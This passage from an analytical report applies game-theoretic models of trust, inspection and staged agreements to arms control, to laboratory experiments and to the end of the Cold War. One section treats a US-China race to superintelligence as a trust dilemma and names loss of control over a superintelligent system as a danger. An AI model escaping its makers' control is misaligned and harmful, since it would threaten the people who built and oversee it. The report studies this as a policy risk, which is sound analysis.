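With nuclear weapons, even a defensive system can threaten the other side. Neither superpower could protect its cities, but each could destroy an attacker in return, and Jervis treats this ability to retaliate as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. A system that shielded one side's cities from missiles would free that side to attack, so some supporters of arms control opposed it, though they were willing to accept a system that protected only a side's own missiles.

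Critics doubt that anyone can reliably tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". German tanks broke through the French lines in 1940, but a French armoured reserve could have stopped them. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Jervis accepts that no definition covers every case, but he thinks some cases are clear enough. Fixed guns and fortresses cannot occupy a neighbour's land, and most governments at the disarmament conferences between the wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker.

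The offence-defence balance is also hard to measure. After the 1973 war, early studies concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given the advantage back to the defence. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to judge. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) argues that critics exaggerate the difficulty. It defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces.

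*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) raises a more damaging objection. It examines railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concludes that technology occasionally favours attack or defence but leaders' perceptions of the balance have little effect on the likelihood of war. If so, a change in technology may alter the formula without affecting what governments do. This counts most against claims about whole periods. A government can still work out whether a particular measure, such as moving its missiles to protected silos, would reduce the harm from a surprise attack.

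### Warning, inspection and stages

Early warning and inspection change the payoffs by giving a state time to respond. Let v be the chance that it discovers cheating early enough to defect as well, so that both sides get P. The cheat then gets T, and the victim S, only with probability 1 − v. The threshold becomes

p > (1 − v)(P − S) / ((1 − v)(P − S) + R − (1 − v)T − vP).

This is the formula for grim trigger with v in place of d, the chance of another round. Inspection can therefore do for a single agreement what the prospect of future dealings does in repeated play, including turning a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The table uses the stag hunt with S=−2 and the running prisoner's dilemma:

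| Chance of timely discovery, v | Threshold in the stag hunt | Threshold in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | None |
| 25% | 55% | None |
| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 75% | 22% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Dividing an agreement into stages has a similar effect. If a state splits the same stag hunt into ten equal stages and stops cooperating after the first betrayal, it risks losing 0.2 instead of 2. Compared with defecting from the start, it needs about 10% trust, the same as with a 90% chance of discovery. Making the stakes smaller would not lower the threshold by itself, since dividing all four payoffs by ten leaves the formula unchanged. The threshold falls because a cheat loses the remaining nine stages. (Small first steps can also act as signals.)

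Dividing cooperation into stages works best when each stage is a separate exchange, as in trade. In disarmament, the risks add up, so a state that has scrapped nine-tenths of its weapons may lose almost as much from a betrayal in the last stage as from a betrayal of the whole agreement.

The bottom row of the table matches the claim in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) that with enough monitoring, states do not need to trust each other, and it does not matter whether one of them is greedy. Verification can replace trust only for the conduct it covers, and only if a state can respond in time. For example, if a country cannot survive a first strike, inspectors who discover the attack as it begins are of little help.

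Inspection also cannot keep a peaceful state from becoming aggressive later, though it may give warning. Inspection lasts only as long as both sides allow it. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

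### When inspection exposes a state to attack

States rarely agree to limit their arms, even though inspections can show whether a state is cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because someone who checks a military base for banned weapons may also find out how to attack it.

In one model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. A deal saves both sides the cost of an arms race or war, and the monitoring state can offer the savings as a reward for compliance. Suppose the reward is worth 10. Secret arming costs 1 per round and has a 10% chance of succeeding in that round, which would bring 40. Before counting the possible loss of the reward, a cheat can expect to gain 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3. It loses the reward if the new weapons appear or if inspectors catch it first. To deter cheating, the chance of this loss must be at least 30%, so inspectors have to catch about 22% of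 the attempts that have not yet succeeded in each round. If success would bring 80, they have to catch about 67%.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. A deal must also meet a security requirement, which is that inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep to the deal. Suppose inspectors reach that point when they can catch 50% of attempts. The first deal is then possible with any detection rate between 22% and 50%. The second is impossible, because inspection good enough to reassure one side would leave the other too exposed.

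Coe and Vaynman find that without this exposure, some deal is always possible, even if one state could cheat by arming quickly and the other would respond slowly. If there were no deal, the first state would arm anyway and the other would respond just as slowly, so an agreement with perfect monitoring makes neither side's military position worse.

How much an inspection exposes depends on what is banned and on the state being inspected. A ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning that material into bombs might require searching many military bases, where inspectors could see much that is unrelated to the ban. A country whose press already reports on its army and economy also has less to hide than one whose government keeps this information secret.

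Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Its government believed that the United States would use the results to help overthrow it. The obstruction left other countries unsure whether Iraq had disarmed, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker, but Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships and other large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Rivals sometimes accept inspections that both sides think would expose little, as with the 1987 INF Treaty on medium-range missiles.

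### Which game is a race to superintelligence?

The right measure also depends on which game the rivals are playing. Theorists disagree about which game describes a race between the United States and China to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that such a race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

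They begin with the assumptions behind the case for racing. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, put their survival first and understand what is at stake. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions. They argue that anyone who accepts them should also expect three dangers:

- **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
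- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they could not control it. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the system.
- **Concentration of power.** Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over everyone else in their own country, which could end democracy there.

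The winner would face these dangers too, so winning alone is worse than mutual restraint (R > T). Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to swap the two unequal outcomes, since as printed it would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. Their text implies T=2, R=10, P=1 and S=0. The threshold is then 1/9, or about 11%, and they conclude that verification could be enough even if it were far from perfect.

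The low threshold depends on how dangerous each state thinks its own project is. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence that it builds. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would be just as bad as losing control, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would do the same. If it thought its own project had only a 1% chance of disaster, it would need to be 99% sure.

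The payoffs in the example reflect only survival. Suppose the United States would also value a safe victory more than mutual restraint. With a 10% risk of disaster, T rises above R once that added value is more than a ninth of the loss from disaster. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States would race even if it were certain that China would hold back. A government that thinks it can win safely therefore acts like the untrustworthy type, even if it has no wish to conquer anyone. Trusting a rival in this race means believing that the rival also thinks winning is too dangerous.

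Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate which game two states are playing. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is. There are four possible results. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, both states pause whatever the other does. At the other extreme, both race regardless, which is most likely when they are almost level. In between, either each state pauses only if the other does, or the leader pauses while the state behind races to catch up. More trust helps only when each state's pause depends on the other's. When both would race regardless, the payoffs have to change first. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause more attractive, so an agreement to share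 the benefits might help.

Other papers model the race as a prisoner's dilemma from the start. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. This measure leaves out shared disaster, which is what makes restraint attractive in Katzke and Futerman's model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also begins with a single prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other.

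The assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage may also be wrong. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block every missile. If he is right, the loser of the race would still have its deterrent. S would then be higher and T lower than the case for racing assumes, so states would need less trust to hold back. Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that a state might still attack because it mistakenly believed its rival was about to gain such a capability.

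Verification would face the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) studies technologies with both civilian and military uses. As Katzke and Futerman summarise its argument, arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can tell the two uses apart and the technology is not spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition, and Vaynman and Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because monitoring it would expose military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but expect a ban on superintelligence projects alone to be easier to check, because such a project would need enormous data centres, which are hard to hide. They concede that this would change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

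How good the inspectors need to be depends on the game. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a one in three chance of timely discovery would lower the required level of trust from 11% to about 7%. In the running example of the prisoner's dilemma, inspection does not change a rational state's choice until the chance of discovery reaches one half.

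## Do people in experiments cooperate when the models say they should?

The models assume that players compare expected payoffs correctly and act on the result. Experimenters can test this because they set the payoffs and can tell each player how likely a partner is to be trustworthy. On the whole, people respond to trust, stakes and payoffs in the direction the models predict. But many trustworthy players defect when they would do better by cooperating, and many people cooperate in games where a selfish player never would.

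### The reassurance game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, play Kydd's two-round reassurance game at Purdue University. They ran 18 sessions of 24 to 43 games each and collected 8,046 observations. In each game, a computer paired the players at random and gave each a type. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3.

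In the second round, a trustworthy player got $1 for mutual cooperation, $0.67 for defecting alone, $0.33 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating alone. These are the payoffs from the running stag hunt example on a different scale, so the trust threshold is still 1/2. An untrustworthy player got $0.67 for mutual cooperation and $1 for defecting alone, with the other payoffs unchanged. First-round payoffs were the same amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. After seeing the partner's first move, each player guessed the partner's type, earning $0.50 if correct, and stated how sure they were.

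Yoder and Haynes deliberately made cooperation easy. They combined three levels of trust with six levels of stakes, and in 14 of the 18 resulting conditions the model predicts that two trustworthy players will always cooperate in the second round. In early trials, which used only the 1/3 trust level, cooperation fell so far short of the predictions that they added the two higher levels.

The stakes had the effects Kydd's model predicts. Untrustworthy players cooperated much less often when the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Trustworthy players cooperated about equally often at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and less often above that. The share of cooperative first moves that came from trustworthy players therefore rose from under 60% at the lowest stakes to nearly 85% at the highest. Seeing a partner cooperate also raised players' trust more when the stakes were high. Trustworthy pairs cooperated most in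 the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, because first-round cooperation was then fairly common and a fairly good sign of trustworthiness.

People cooperated much less than predicted. Across all levels of trust, second-round cooperation between trustworthy pairs peaked at just over 40%, at stakes of 0.6. When the level of trust was 2/3, it peaked at 54%, at stakes of 1. When the level of trust was 1/3, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80% of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although the model predicts that they will always cooperate at stakes of 0.8 and 1.

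These figures understate how often individual players cooperated, since a pair counts as cooperating only if both members do. If the two choices were independent, a pair rate of 54% would mean each player cooperated about 73% of the time.

Some of the defectors may have been right to defect, given how often others did. With 2/3 trust, a trustworthy player in a single round should cooperate only if trustworthy partners do so at least 75% of the time. Yoder and Haynes recalculated the best choices from the participants' actual behaviour. Under the conditions in which trustworthy players should still have cooperated in the first round, they defected 43.4% of the time. With 2/3 trust and stakes of 0.6, for example, cooperating in the first round earned an expected $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting.

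Yoder and Haynes attribute much of this to pessimism. After seeing a partner cooperate, players who had defected raised their trust by 19 percentage points on average, while those who had cooperated raised it by 25. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people make the worst-case assumptions that offensive realists describe, but that they do so because of their own disposition and not as a rational response to their situation. They accept that dislike of risk may also have played a part. Inattention could also explain the poorer guesses, but participants' comments suggested that they largely understood the game, and their behaviour changed little during a session.

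It is uncertain how far these results apply to governments. Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers reason better than students, stakes should affect them too, but students' low rates of cooperation may be misleading. They also note that many of their students came from a strong economics programme and probably understood the incentives better than most people. But a trustworthy player who cooperated alone lost at most about 67 cents in a round compared with mutual defection, so the experiment cannot show how leaders act when a mistake could lose them a war.

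### How well the threshold predicts cooperation in repeated play

The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette covers many more payoffs. It pools data from 15 papers on the prisoner's dilemma, with 2,415 participants, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. Most of the experiments used repeated games with no fixed end, and participants played several of these games, usually with a new partner for each one.

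The chance of another round affects cooperation much more once people have had practice. In 1978, Roth and Murnighan had people play one repeated game against a programmed opponent. When the chance of another round rose from about 10% to about 90%, first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. For the same payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate from the newer experiments that the same change produces a similarly small rise in a participant's first game, from 49% to 62%. By the fifteenth game, it raises cooperation from 20% to 81%.

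The survey compares first-round cooperation according to whether mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium and whether grim trigger is risk-dominant, with a threshold of 50% or less.

| Condition | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Grim trigger is not risk-dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
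| Grim trigger is risk-dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The first condition appears necessary for lasting cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had already found that cooperation falls to low levels as players gain experience when no equilibrium supports it. But neither condition guarantees that most people will cooperate.

The basin measure, the belief a player needs before grim trigger becomes the better choice, explains some of the remaining variation. In one experiment with a continuation probability of 0.875, the belief needed was only about 5%, and 86% of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game. Another experiment used the equivalent of the running prisoner's dilemma with S lowered from 0 to −15 and a continuation probability of 0.75. Mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium, but the belief needed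 was 80%, and very few participants cooperated.

When the belief needed was below 50%, each further drop of 10 percentage points was associated with about 9 points more cooperation in the seventh game and 11 in the fifteenth. Above 50%, the same drop was associated with only 3 or 4 points more, and by the fifteenth game the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell whether this measure predicts cooperation better than a related one, the amount by which the continuation probability exceeds the minimum for risk dominance, because the two are almost perfectly correlated in the existing experiments.

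The basin measure includes only grim trigger and always defecting, but people's actual strategies are similar. In 15 of 17 sets of results, always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat together accounted for most of what people did. Adding tit for tat leaves the threshold unchanged because it earns the same as grim trigger against all three strategies. In an experiment where participants stated their strategies, 12% chose to always defect when the belief needed to cooperate was about 16%, and 47% did so when it was about 81%.

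Unlike most of these experiments, the one by Boczoń and colleagues was designed to test the basin measure. It varied both the payoffs and the number of players. The measure predicted a clear difference in cooperation within four pairs of conditions, and all four differences went in the predicted direction. In two other pairs, the payoffs made cooperation safer and the larger group made it riskier, by amounts that should have cancelled out. Cooperation after the first round was about the same within each of these pairs, but first-round choices did not fit the prediction as well. Boczoń and colleagues conclude that the measure predicts long-term cooperation better than behaviour in first encounters.

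When participants could talk freely before play, 95% cooperated in the first round, and most kept cooperating. But discussion did not produce lasting cooperation when the probability of another round was so low that cooperating was worthwhile only for a player who was certain the others would cooperate. Discussion therefore worked by removing doubt about what others would do, and only where the incentives already supported cooperation.

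The measure also helps explain cooperation in games with a fixed number of rounds, where backward reasoning predicts defection in every round. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) find that it accounts for an important part of the differences in how much people cooperate at the start.

### Does trust matter more when interests conflict more?

The researchers in these repeated-play experiments mostly inferred people's beliefs from the payoffs and their choices, while psychologists have more often asked participants directly. Balliet and Van Lange (2012), in *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, combined 212 results from studies conducted between 1960 and 2011, all using prisoner's dilemmas or similar games in which defecting always brought a player more money. Expecting others to cooperate had a correlation of 0.58 with cooperating, which is strong for this kind of research. General trust in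 other people, measured by questionnaire, had a correlation of only 0.26.

The correlation was just as strong in single games as in repeated ones, even though a selfish player in a single prisoner's dilemma should defect whatever they expect the other player to do. Many participants evidently cared about something besides their own earnings. If their dislike of exploiting a cooperator was strong enough, they were in effect playing a stag hunt.

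Balliet and Van Lange measured the conflict of interest by dividing R − P by T − S. A lower result means a sharper conflict, and this report's running example of the prisoner's dilemma scores 0.4. The correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.65 in games that scored 0.33 and 0.45 in games that scored 0.5. They suggest that people think harder about whether others will resist the temptation to exploit when that temptation is greater, and that in milder conflicts people cooperate for other reasons, such as making a good impression.

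Balliet and Van Lange found no clear effect of conflict for general trust alone, but they had only 25 results. The pattern for both kinds of trust together remained after they allowed for other differences between the studies. But their measure cannot show whether greed or fear is responsible. If T fell to 4 and S to −1 in the running game, the score would still be 0.4, but the temptation to exploit would be half as large and the loss from being exploited twice as large.

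The correlations also do not prove that trust causes cooperation. People who intend to cooperate may assume that others are like them. Balliet and Van Lange found no significant difference between studies that asked about expectations before the choice and those that asked afterwards, but people could make that assumption at either time.

Expectations were less closely tied to cooperation when groups played against groups (0.43) than when individuals played each other (0.60). Controlling for other features of the studies weakened this difference. If the difference is real, it is a reason to be cautious about applying results about individuals to states.

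### Starting small or trusting fully

Most of these games offer only a choice between cooperating and defecting. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested whether people do better when they can increase their trust in steps. Their 684 student participants played repeated trust games, in which a sender moves first and a receiver second. In each round, the sender could choose no, low, medium or high trust in one version of the game, and only no or high trust in the other.

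In the basic all-or-nothing game, a sender got 24 by not trusting, 56 if the receiver honoured her trust and 0 if he betrayed it. In a single meeting, the threshold for trusting would be a 43% chance (24/56) that he would honour it. Because there was a 75% chance of another round, the threshold fell to 16% for a sender who would stop trusting after one betrayal. The receivers' later earnings shrank from round to round, so a selfish receiver would always betray high trust.

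One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always honoured trust, and the senders knew this. A sender could therefore be at least 12.5% sure that her receiver would honour her trust, and more sure if she thought some of the human receivers were honest. The other seven receivers were all human in the first three conditions. In the fourth, three of the seven were computers that always betrayed trust.

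| Condition | Trust needed for all-or-nothing trust | Share of human receivers who must be honest | Senders who did not trust in either of the first two rounds (all-or-nothing) | Share of possible joint gains: stepwise | Share of possible joint gains: all-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 16% | 4% | 22% | 33% | 46% |
| Larger loss from betrayal | 26% | 15% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| Smaller gain from honoured trust | 33% | 24% | 43% | 38% | 38% |
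| Smaller gain, and three receivers always betray | 33% | 42% | 61% | 13% | 1% |

The last two rows have the same payoffs and therefore the same threshold, but senders had good reason to trust less in the final condition. The share who withheld trust in both rounds rose from 43% to 61%.

Starting small clearly helped only in that condition. When senders there had to trust fully or not at all, most took no risk, and there were almost no joint gains. In the basic game, enough senders were willing to trust fully that moving in steps only delayed the larger gains. In the two middle conditions, the differences in joint gains were too small to be statistically significant.

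When senders could raise trust in steps, most began with low trust. Strategies that raised trust gradually and stopped after a betrayal also earned them more than the alternatives. But receivers tended to honour high trust more often in the all-or-nothing game. Kartal and colleagues suggest that being tested may make honest receivers feel distrusted, or that the stepwise game may draw attention to the profits from betrayal.

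The experiment supports Hua and Watson's case for starting small when trust is low. It also shows that when trust is already high enough for the full step, taking smaller steps can lower the two sides' combined payoff.

### Sharp change or gradual change?

The experiments show nothing like the jump in cooperation from 0 to 100% that would occur at the threshold if everyone knew it and held the same belief. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, the main change where grim trigger becomes risk-dominant is that cooperation starts to rise faster as the belief needed falls further below 50%. The estimates imply little or no jump at that point, although they are imprecise.

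Cooperation in a group can change gradually even if each person switches abruptly. Suppose people's beliefs about how likely their partners are to cooperate are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and each person cooperates exactly when his belief exceeds the threshold. Then 60% of people cooperate when the threshold is 40%, and 70% cooperate when it is 30%. Cooperation rises by 10 points for every 10-point fall in the threshold, close to the rises of 9 and 11 points in the experiments with thresholds below 50%.

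But individuals do not switch sharply between defecting and cooperating either, at least when they can avoid it. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Heuer and Orland (2019) had 97 students play once with each of ten partners. Defecting earned only 5 to 10 cents more per partner than cooperating. One group had to treat all ten partners alike, and 75% of them cooperated. The other group could choose how many times to cooperate, and cooperated 60% of the time on average.

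A player who maximises her expected payoff would cooperate either with all ten partners or with none, even if each act of exploitation made her feel equally guilty. Most players who could choose a number in between did so. Their cooperation also followed their expectations more closely, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.14 among those who could not. Many people seem to match the amount of cooperation they expect rather than cooperate only when it exceeds a threshold.

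Money payoffs also give only a rough idea of each person's threshold, because they don't show how bad a player would feel about exploiting a cooperator. In Heuer and Orland's game, a selfish player has no threshold, but a player for whom exploiting a cooperator feels as bad as losing 15 cents has a threshold of 50%. If it feels as bad as losing 30 cents, the threshold is 20%.

As people play more games, cooperation tends to grow where grim trigger is risk-dominant and decline where it is not. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, people were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their previous partner had done so, and about 6 points more likely if the previous game had lasted 15 rounds instead of 5. A few early encounters can therefore lead two groups that start with beliefs near the threshold to behave very differently.

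In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) built a simple model of this process. Experience and payoffs affect only the first move of each repeated game, and later moves depend only on what happened in the previous round. The model predicted cooperation in new data at least as well as harder-to-interpret machine-learning methods and models with more parameters.

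Yoder and Haynes, by contrast, found no sign of learning. Their participants faced a new combination of trust, stakes and type in each game, which may have made it harder to learn what to expect. Rival governments may be in a similar position, because they face few crises and no two are alike.

The threshold therefore predicts which of two situations will produce more cooperation better than it predicts what a particular pair will do. It is most informative when it is very low or very high, and when people have had time to learn how others behave. A threshold near the middle is little help in predicting a single case, especially since both sides have to cooperate.

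## Does the record of rival states fit the models?

Historians, unlike experimenters, have to infer the payoffs and each side's trust from documents and conduct, and they do so already knowing the outcome. The end of the Cold War is the most useful case because trust between the United States and the Soviet Union rose from very little to a good deal within about five years, and memoirs, minutes and declassified memoranda show some of what each side thought at the time.

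### Gorbachev's concessions as costly signals

When Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, American officials expected little change. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, a study of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), quote an internal memorandum in which President Reagan described him as "totally dedicated to traditional Soviet goals". Between 1987 and 1989, Gorbachev took four steps that an expansionist leader would have found expensive:

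| Date | Step | What the Soviet Union gave up |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | INF Treaty | A whole class of missiles, 1,846 of them against 846 American ones, and the privacy of some military sites |
| May 1988 to February 1989 | Withdrawal from Afghanistan | Direct military support for an allied government, after nine years of war |
| December 1988 | Promise to cut 500,000 troops and pull six tank divisions out of Eastern Europe | Much of its capacity for a surprise attack, with nothing asked in return |
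| 1989 | No use of force as communist governments fell in Eastern Europe | Control of its allies and of the territory between itself and NATO |

Kydd calls the INF Treaty the "first important costly signal" of peaceful Soviet intentions. In his reading, Gorbachev deliberately took steps an expansionist would not have taken. An expansionist would have needed missiles and tank divisions in Europe to threaten the West, while a security seeker with thousands of long-range nuclear weapons could manage without them. Letting Eastern Europe go is the hardest step to explain as a trick, because it gave up the kind of territory an expansionist would want to gain.

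Western beliefs did change. In Red Square in May 1988, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era". The treaty and the start of the Afghan withdrawal could have helped persuade him, but the troop cuts and the events of 1989 came later. Those may have mattered more to his successor, George Bush. Relations cooled for some months after Bush took office in January 1989, but by the autumn he was offering more than a dozen proposals for closer cooperation.

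A gesture that required less sacrifice had much less effect. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Any Soviet leader could have announced this without giving anything up, and Washington rejected it. Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev wrote that the hand Gorbachev had extended was "left suspended in mid-air". Kydd's model predicts this contrast.

### Did domestic reform come first?

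Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, whose model shows how domestic policies can build trust abroad, think the change began before the INF Treaty. In December 1986, Gorbachev freed the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled that this impressed some of Gorbachev's severest critics. Exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from 1,000 in 1986 to 80,000 in 1988. Over the same period, new laws legalised private enterprise, let state firms set their output according to demand, and permitted co-operatives.

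Western politicians treated these reforms as evidence about foreign policy. Journalists covering Margaret Thatcher's meeting with Gorbachev in late 1987 noticed that she gave the reforms almost as much weight as the arms talks. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote in 1988 that they had "undeniably improved" the climate for dealing with Moscow. A Communist Party conference that summer dealt little with foreign affairs, but the CIA's senior Soviet analyst later called the conference and the leadership changes that September the turning point. Until then, he said, a sceptic could still argue that the country would drift back to its old ways.

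The Soviet leaders seemed unworried that the West might take advantage of the reforms. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, even invited Shultz to give him a list of people who wanted to emigrate, though he would hardly have been so casual about missile sites.

This is good evidence that domestic reform affected Western opinion, but weaker evidence that reform came before military concessions. In 1986, months before Sakharov's release, Gorbachev told his negotiators at a conference in Stockholm to accept on-site inspections of military activity in Europe. Domestic and military concessions therefore overlapped, and the officials who praised the reforms had seen both.

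When a government becomes more liberal and Western trust in it rises, the reason may be that democracies trust countries that resemble them. After the 1961 coup in South Korea, however, American trust in Park Chung-hee's military government rose even though it suppressed communists and modernised the economy by decree. American officials trusted Park more because they saw evidence that he shared their hostility to communism.

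In that case, the United States risked more than Park's government did. If it had recognised and supported a government that then turned communist, it would have been embarrassed and wasted its money, so it waited. Park's government was fairly confident of American support if it could prove itself, and it valued its reforms for their own sake. It later hosted American troops and sent soldiers to fight in Vietnam. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus suspect that other right-wing dictatorships reassured Washington in the same way, but they examine only this one.

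### Did Gorbachev have to trust Reagan first?

Kydd's account is mainly about how the Americans came to trust the Soviet Union. Wheeler and colleagues ask why Gorbachev was willing to take the risks. Starting from Reagan's favourite Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", they argue that a state will let in foreign inspectors only if it already has some trust in the other side, because inspection makes it vulnerable. They reject the view that verification replaces trust in arms control and that a demand for strict inspection is therefore a sign of suspicion.

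In their account, Gorbachev's trust in Reagan grew out of personal meetings. At Geneva in November 1985, each leader pledged not to seek military superiority. At Reykjavik in October 1986, they came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but Reagan would not give up his plan for a missile shield. Gorbachev nevertheless told his former ambassador in Washington that he could work with Reagan. He then made three concessions in 1987. In February he stopped insisting that any INF agreement depend on limits to the missile shield. In June he accepted inspections of the places where the missiles were made and stored, and in July he offered to remove intermediate- and shorter-range missiles from Asia as well as Europe.

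Wheeler and colleagues distinguish two things Gorbachev had to believe about Reagan: that he meant no harm, which they call authenticity, and that he could deliver what he promised, which they call capacity. Gorbachev had reason to doubt Reagan's capacity, because Reagan's party had lost the Senate in November 1986 and the Iran-Contra scandal was weakening his presidency. Kydd's definition of trust covers only motives, but the threshold depends on the chance that the other side will actually cooperate. If Gorbachev was 80% sure of Reagan's motives and thought a well-meaning Reagan had a 70% chance of getting an agreement through, he should have been only 56% confident that Reagan would cooperate.

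This account is compatible with the reassurance game. In that game, a trustworthy player will risk a bigger first step if she trusts the other side more. So if the meetings raised Gorbachev's trust, the model also predicts bigger concessions.

The disagreement is about whether meetings can raise trust at all. In the model, friendly conversation can't raise trust, because a hostile president would also have every reason to be charming. Wheeler and colleagues cite several participants who thought the meetings changed Gorbachev's mind. One of them, Chernyaev, said that after Reykjavik Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan to his inner circle as he had before.

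Documents from the time are less warm than the memoirs. Gorbachev later called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a "milestone". But during the meeting he accused the American government of "very real extortion", and soon afterwards he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new. He still made two of his three concessions in the following three months. His trust in Reagan may have survived the disappointment, or he may have had other reasons to continue.

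He may also have learned from the Americans' restraint. They did not match his concessions, but they did not exploit them either. Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, said the administration followed three rules: it would not try to undermine the Soviet system, it would keep negotiating on arms despite other disputes, and it would not gloat in public. A model with only two moves cannot represent this restraint, because failing to return a concession and exploiting one both count as defection. In a 2006 review of Kydd's book, Slantchev makes the related criticism that players with only two moves cannot tailor their behaviour to show their own preferences or draw out the other side's.

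### Concessions from weakness

A common objection to both accounts is that the Soviet economy left Gorbachev no choice. If that is right, he did not need to trust Reagan, and his concessions were weak evidence of his aims. Suppose an American official in 1985 put the chance that the Soviet leader was peaceful at 10%, and thought a peaceful leader would make these concessions 90% of the time. If an expansionist would have made them only 10% of the time, the concessions should have raised the official's trust to 50%. If economic trouble would have driven an expansionist to make them 60% of the time, trust should have risen only to about 14%.

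Wheeler and colleagues accept that Gorbachev could hardly have won support for his policies if the economy had been strong, but they deny that weakness made those policies inevitable. Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would probably have been more confrontational even with the same weak economy. This reply is reasonable, though it relies on a guess about how the two men would have acted, and it is more convincing about the decision to negotiate than about any particular concession.

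Another objection is that the concessions were safe because the Soviet nuclear arsenal would still have deterred an attack. If so, the payoff from being exploited, S in the model, was not very low, and Gorbachev needed little trust. Wheeler and colleagues answer that what matters is how vulnerable the decision-makers felt. The General Staff, the Ministry of Defence and the KGB all opposed the inspections agreed at Stockholm, and the chief of the General Staff repeatedly accused the Soviet negotiator of treason.

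That shows real fear, but about an agreement other than the INF Treaty, which Coe and Vaynman count as a case in which both sides expected inspections to expose little. Both claims could be true if the Stockholm inspections were the frightening precedent and the missile inspections were easier to accept afterward. The greater act of trust would then have been accepting the Stockholm inspections in 1986, before Reykjavik, when Gorbachev had met Reagan only once.

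### The origins of the Cold War

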